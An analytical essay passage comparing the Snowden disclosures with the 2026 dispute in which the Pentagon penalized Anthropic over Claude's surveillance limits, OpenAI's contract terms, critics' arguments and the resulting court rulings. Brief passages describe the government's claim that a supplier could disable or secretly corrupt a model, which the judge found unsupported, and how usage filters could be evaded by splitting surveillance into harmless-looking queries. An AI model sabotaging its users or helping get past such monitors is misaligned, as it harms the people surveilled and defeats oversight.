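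Critics had some grounds for distrust. Nakasone had lobbied Congress to renew Section 702. In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, he confirmed that the NSA bought commercial records of internet traffic, including traffic that stayed entirely inside the United States. He defended the purchases, saying the records were useful against hackers and did not include the content of messages. Nothing public shows that he gave the NSA access to OpenAI's users, and Snowden offered no evidence that this was the purpose of the appointment.

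### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing partly on the two sides' emails.

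In fall 2025, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

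Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Anthropic argued that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law does not protect against surveillance the law allows, and agencies hold that they can lawfully buy Americans' location histories without a warrant. The company also had a practical worry that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that military decisions belonged to the department, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

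The disagreement was reportedly narrower than the term "mass surveillance" suggests. According to a New York Times report that Techdirt quotes, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. The Times relied on unnamed people briefed on the negotiations, so these details are less certain than the contents of the emails.

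If the report is right, Anthropic was willing to help analyze the kind of material that PRISM supplies, including Americans' incidentally collected messages, but objected to a practice that hardly featured in Snowden's documents. People who heard only that the company was resisting mass surveillance, and thought of the Snowden disclosures, would probably have assumed that it objected to analyzing such material.

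### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's main argument was that AI companies should not decide the limits on military use of their systems. Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and voters can replace the politicians who run it, but nobody elects AI company executives. If every supplier added its own moral limits to the law, a commander might have to check several companies' policies before using one system. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belonged to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

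Michael gave two examples of the danger. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to expect to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the raid or had sought any role in operations beyond enforcing its two limits. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid. Still, a general could reasonably dislike having to call Anthropic for an exception during a war.

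The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He may have been sincere, but his denial did not answer Anthropic's objection, because officials who wanted to analyze commercial bulk data might not count that as surveillance. The 1978 act regulates "electronic surveillance", which it defines mainly by the use of a device to acquire communications or other information, and buying a file from a data broker generally falls outside that definition.

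### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, said OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract let the military use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It required any handling of private information for intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the 1978 act, Executive Order 12333 and other rules. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

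OpenAI said its safeguards were better than a usage policy alone. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind filters it controlled and could update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would work with the government. Lin's findings partly support this comparison, since Anthropic could neither technically enforce its written limits for the Pentagon nor see how the military was using Claude. If OpenAI's filters work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation.

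OpenAI amended the contract on March 2. The new text bars the government from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the company's services without a new agreement.

| | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI's terms on February 28 | OpenAI's terms after March 2 |
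|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed, two banned | All lawful purposes, within stated limits | Unchanged |
| NSA | Reportedly allowed to analyze material collected under the 1978 act | Not mentioned | Needs a new agreement |
| Purchased data on Americans | Reportedly wanted a binding ban | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners abroad | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
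| Company's view of use | None | Filters and cleared staff | Unchanged |

On paper, the amended agreement addressed the point on which Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed, and it was stricter about the NSA than Anthropic had been. The Pentagon had accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused Anthropic. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or found the new wording less restrictive than it looks.

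### "The intelligence community's dictionary"

Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, made the most detailed attack on the original terms. He argued that OpenAI had adopted "the intelligence community's dictionary", the unusual meanings that officials had spent decades giving ordinary words. By those meanings, incidentally collecting Americans' messages under Executive Order 12333 is not surveillance of Americans, so a contract that defines its limits by reference to the order may allow such collection.

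Masnick focused on the word "unconstrained" because every NSA program has some rules, so officials could say that none of the agency's monitoring is unconstrained. The words "as consistent with these authorities" make this worse, because the same rules that permit the monitoring also determine whether it breaks the ban. He also thought it telling that OpenAI's text did not mention commercial bulk data.

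James Clapper's answer to Congress and the Pentagon's old definition of "collected" support Masnick's general point that officials have used their own meanings of words to reassure people. His claim that OpenAI probably understood this history perfectly well is speculation. His argument also applies in part to Anthropic, since a company that lets the NSA use its model under the 1978 act accepts the same official meanings of "target" and "incidental".

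The March amendments addressed his complaint about commercial data and made the executive order less important, because the agency that uses the order most could no longer use the models under this contract. Some of the problem with the wording remained, because the ban covers "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. Suppose a military analyst looking for foreign spies asks a model to use purchased phone locations to find everyone who visited a foreign consulate in Chicago. Most of the people on the list might be Americans applying for visas. OpenAI could say the analyst had deliberately monitored them, while the department could say it was monitoring foreigners and had found the Americans incidentally.

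OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts give an exact date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but identify the surveillance laws only by the years Congress first passed them. The full contract may be clearer about which versions of those laws apply.

### Barak's defense

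Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defended the company's agreement in a personal essay on Windows on Theory, though he shared many of the critics' fears. He wrote that Americans would probably never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden, and that secrecy makes abuse of AI in classified work especially hard to detect. He therefore welcomed the public attention to the agreement. He also called the possible punishment of Anthropic terrible.

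But Barak thought critics were spending too much time on the contract's individual words. In his view, a contract matters because it gives the company and the military a shared understanding of what the models are for, but it mattered more whether OpenAI could build safeguards that worked. He was glad that the company would start with easier cases than the NSA's. He wanted AI developers to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance, as they do the risk that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon.

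Masnick and Barak drew different lessons from the same history. Masnick concluded that nobody should rely on official definitions, while Barak concluded that somebody inside a secret program must be able to see what is happening. Snowden's documents support both lessons. They exposed misleading language and showed that companies often did not know how the agencies were using their networks, as when the NSA tapped Google's cables.

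Barak's essay also includes an example that complicates his defense. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might look proper to the AI agent conducting it, because the agent would not know why its superiors had chosen that person. A filter on military requests could fail in the same way. If officials split a surveillance project into thousands of ordinary-looking questions, OpenAI would have to notice the pattern, and its cleared staff would have to be willing to report it. OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation, but a company with a valuable government customer has reasons to accept an innocent explanation.

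### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws to label it a supply chain risk. Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's main measures on March 26. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostile manner in the press. On March 4, two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very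 close" to a deal.

Lin also held that the first of the two laws, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, did not apply to Anthropic. The government first suggested that the company could disable Claude during an operation. It later accepted that this was not its real concern and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence for this and set the label aside.

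Her ruling did not decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, whether it may buy Americans' data in bulk, or whether Anthropic's limits were wise. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, adds that she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Guariglia works for the EFF, which supported Anthropic in the case. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

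Joel Thayer (2026) argued against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objected that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to that argument. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The fullest account of the opinion is in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply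 Label* (2026).

The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The judges agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term. Henderson thought the law covered deception and sabotage, but not a company openly enforcing its own conditions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being officially labeled a security threat.

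The two courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. Lin's reading explains the insults and the breadth of the measures, and the appeals court's explains the timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but was penalized only after it rejected the term. The government may have had both motives.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In the meantime the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

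### What the comparison with 2013 makes clearer

Comparing the dispute with the Snowden affair draws attention to secret law. OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract, and the FISA court's March 2026 opinion on software filters is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what "lawful" allows. The comparison also gives people a reason to ask what officials mean by "surveillance" before accepting a promise not to conduct it.

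The comparison also shows how much the public still depends on leaks. Outsiders learned about the commercial data from anonymous sources. They could read the two sides' emails only because Anthropic sued, and it could sue because the President and the Defense Secretary had punished it by name on social media. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* could not prove that the government had targeted them, and neither could most Americans whose location records the Pentagon might buy. The lawsuits therefore revealed much about the negotiations but almost nothing about any surveillance.

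Defenders of the agencies can fairly object that the comparison is out of date, because Congress has since ended the bulk phone-records program and tightened the rules on searching for Americans' messages. Calling an AI contract "the next PRISM" may also lead people to assume that officials are lying before anyone has shown that they are. These objections are more convincing for programs that the FISA court supervises than for purchases from data brokers, where Congress has changed much less.

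### What it leaves out

In 2026, as in 2013, the American argument about surveillance was largely about Americans. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on mass surveillance protected people in the United States and American citizens. Barak acknowledged that OpenAI's contract did not rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries, and said that keeping the NSA out only partly relieved his concern. The NSA was already collecting call metadata in Kenya in 2013, and the difference between the two companies' terms may not matter much to someone there.

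Chinese state media have criticized the weaker protection that American law gives foreigners. In 2014 the People's Daily accused Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook of working with PRISM to monitor China. China Daily's short video item *From the PRISM scandal to AI weaponization* (2026) claims that the surveillance PRISM revealed "is not history" and that the United States has added AI to its cyberwarfare tools. The item's text accuses the American government and does not name an AI company, though it may still make foreign customers wary of American models. It offers no evidence about AI and leaves out China's own surveillance, such as the policing platform in Xinjiang. But the complaint about American law is accurate, and European judges have made it too.

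People who remember the disclosures mainly as a story about the NSA may also overlook how companies use personal data for their own purposes. In February 2026 many commentators treated AI companies as a possible check on the state. But the limits in the Pentagon contracts do not restrict how Anthropic or OpenAI uses its ordinary customers' conversations, or how an advertiser uses a language model to study people's worries.

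Mistakes and bias get less attention too. Most of the argument over Snowden's documents was about whether the NSA should have people's data, and much less was about whether the agency drew the right conclusions from it. Anthropic's objections were partly about reliability, but reliability got little attention in the debate over official definitions. A lawful search can still produce a list of innocent people, and the errors may affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, tested face recognition programs and found that many produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

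Local police use of face recognition has even less to do with the Snowden disclosures. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a shoplifter. The case involved no secret court, intelligence agency or bulk interception, and limits in a Pentagon contract would not have prevented the arrest.
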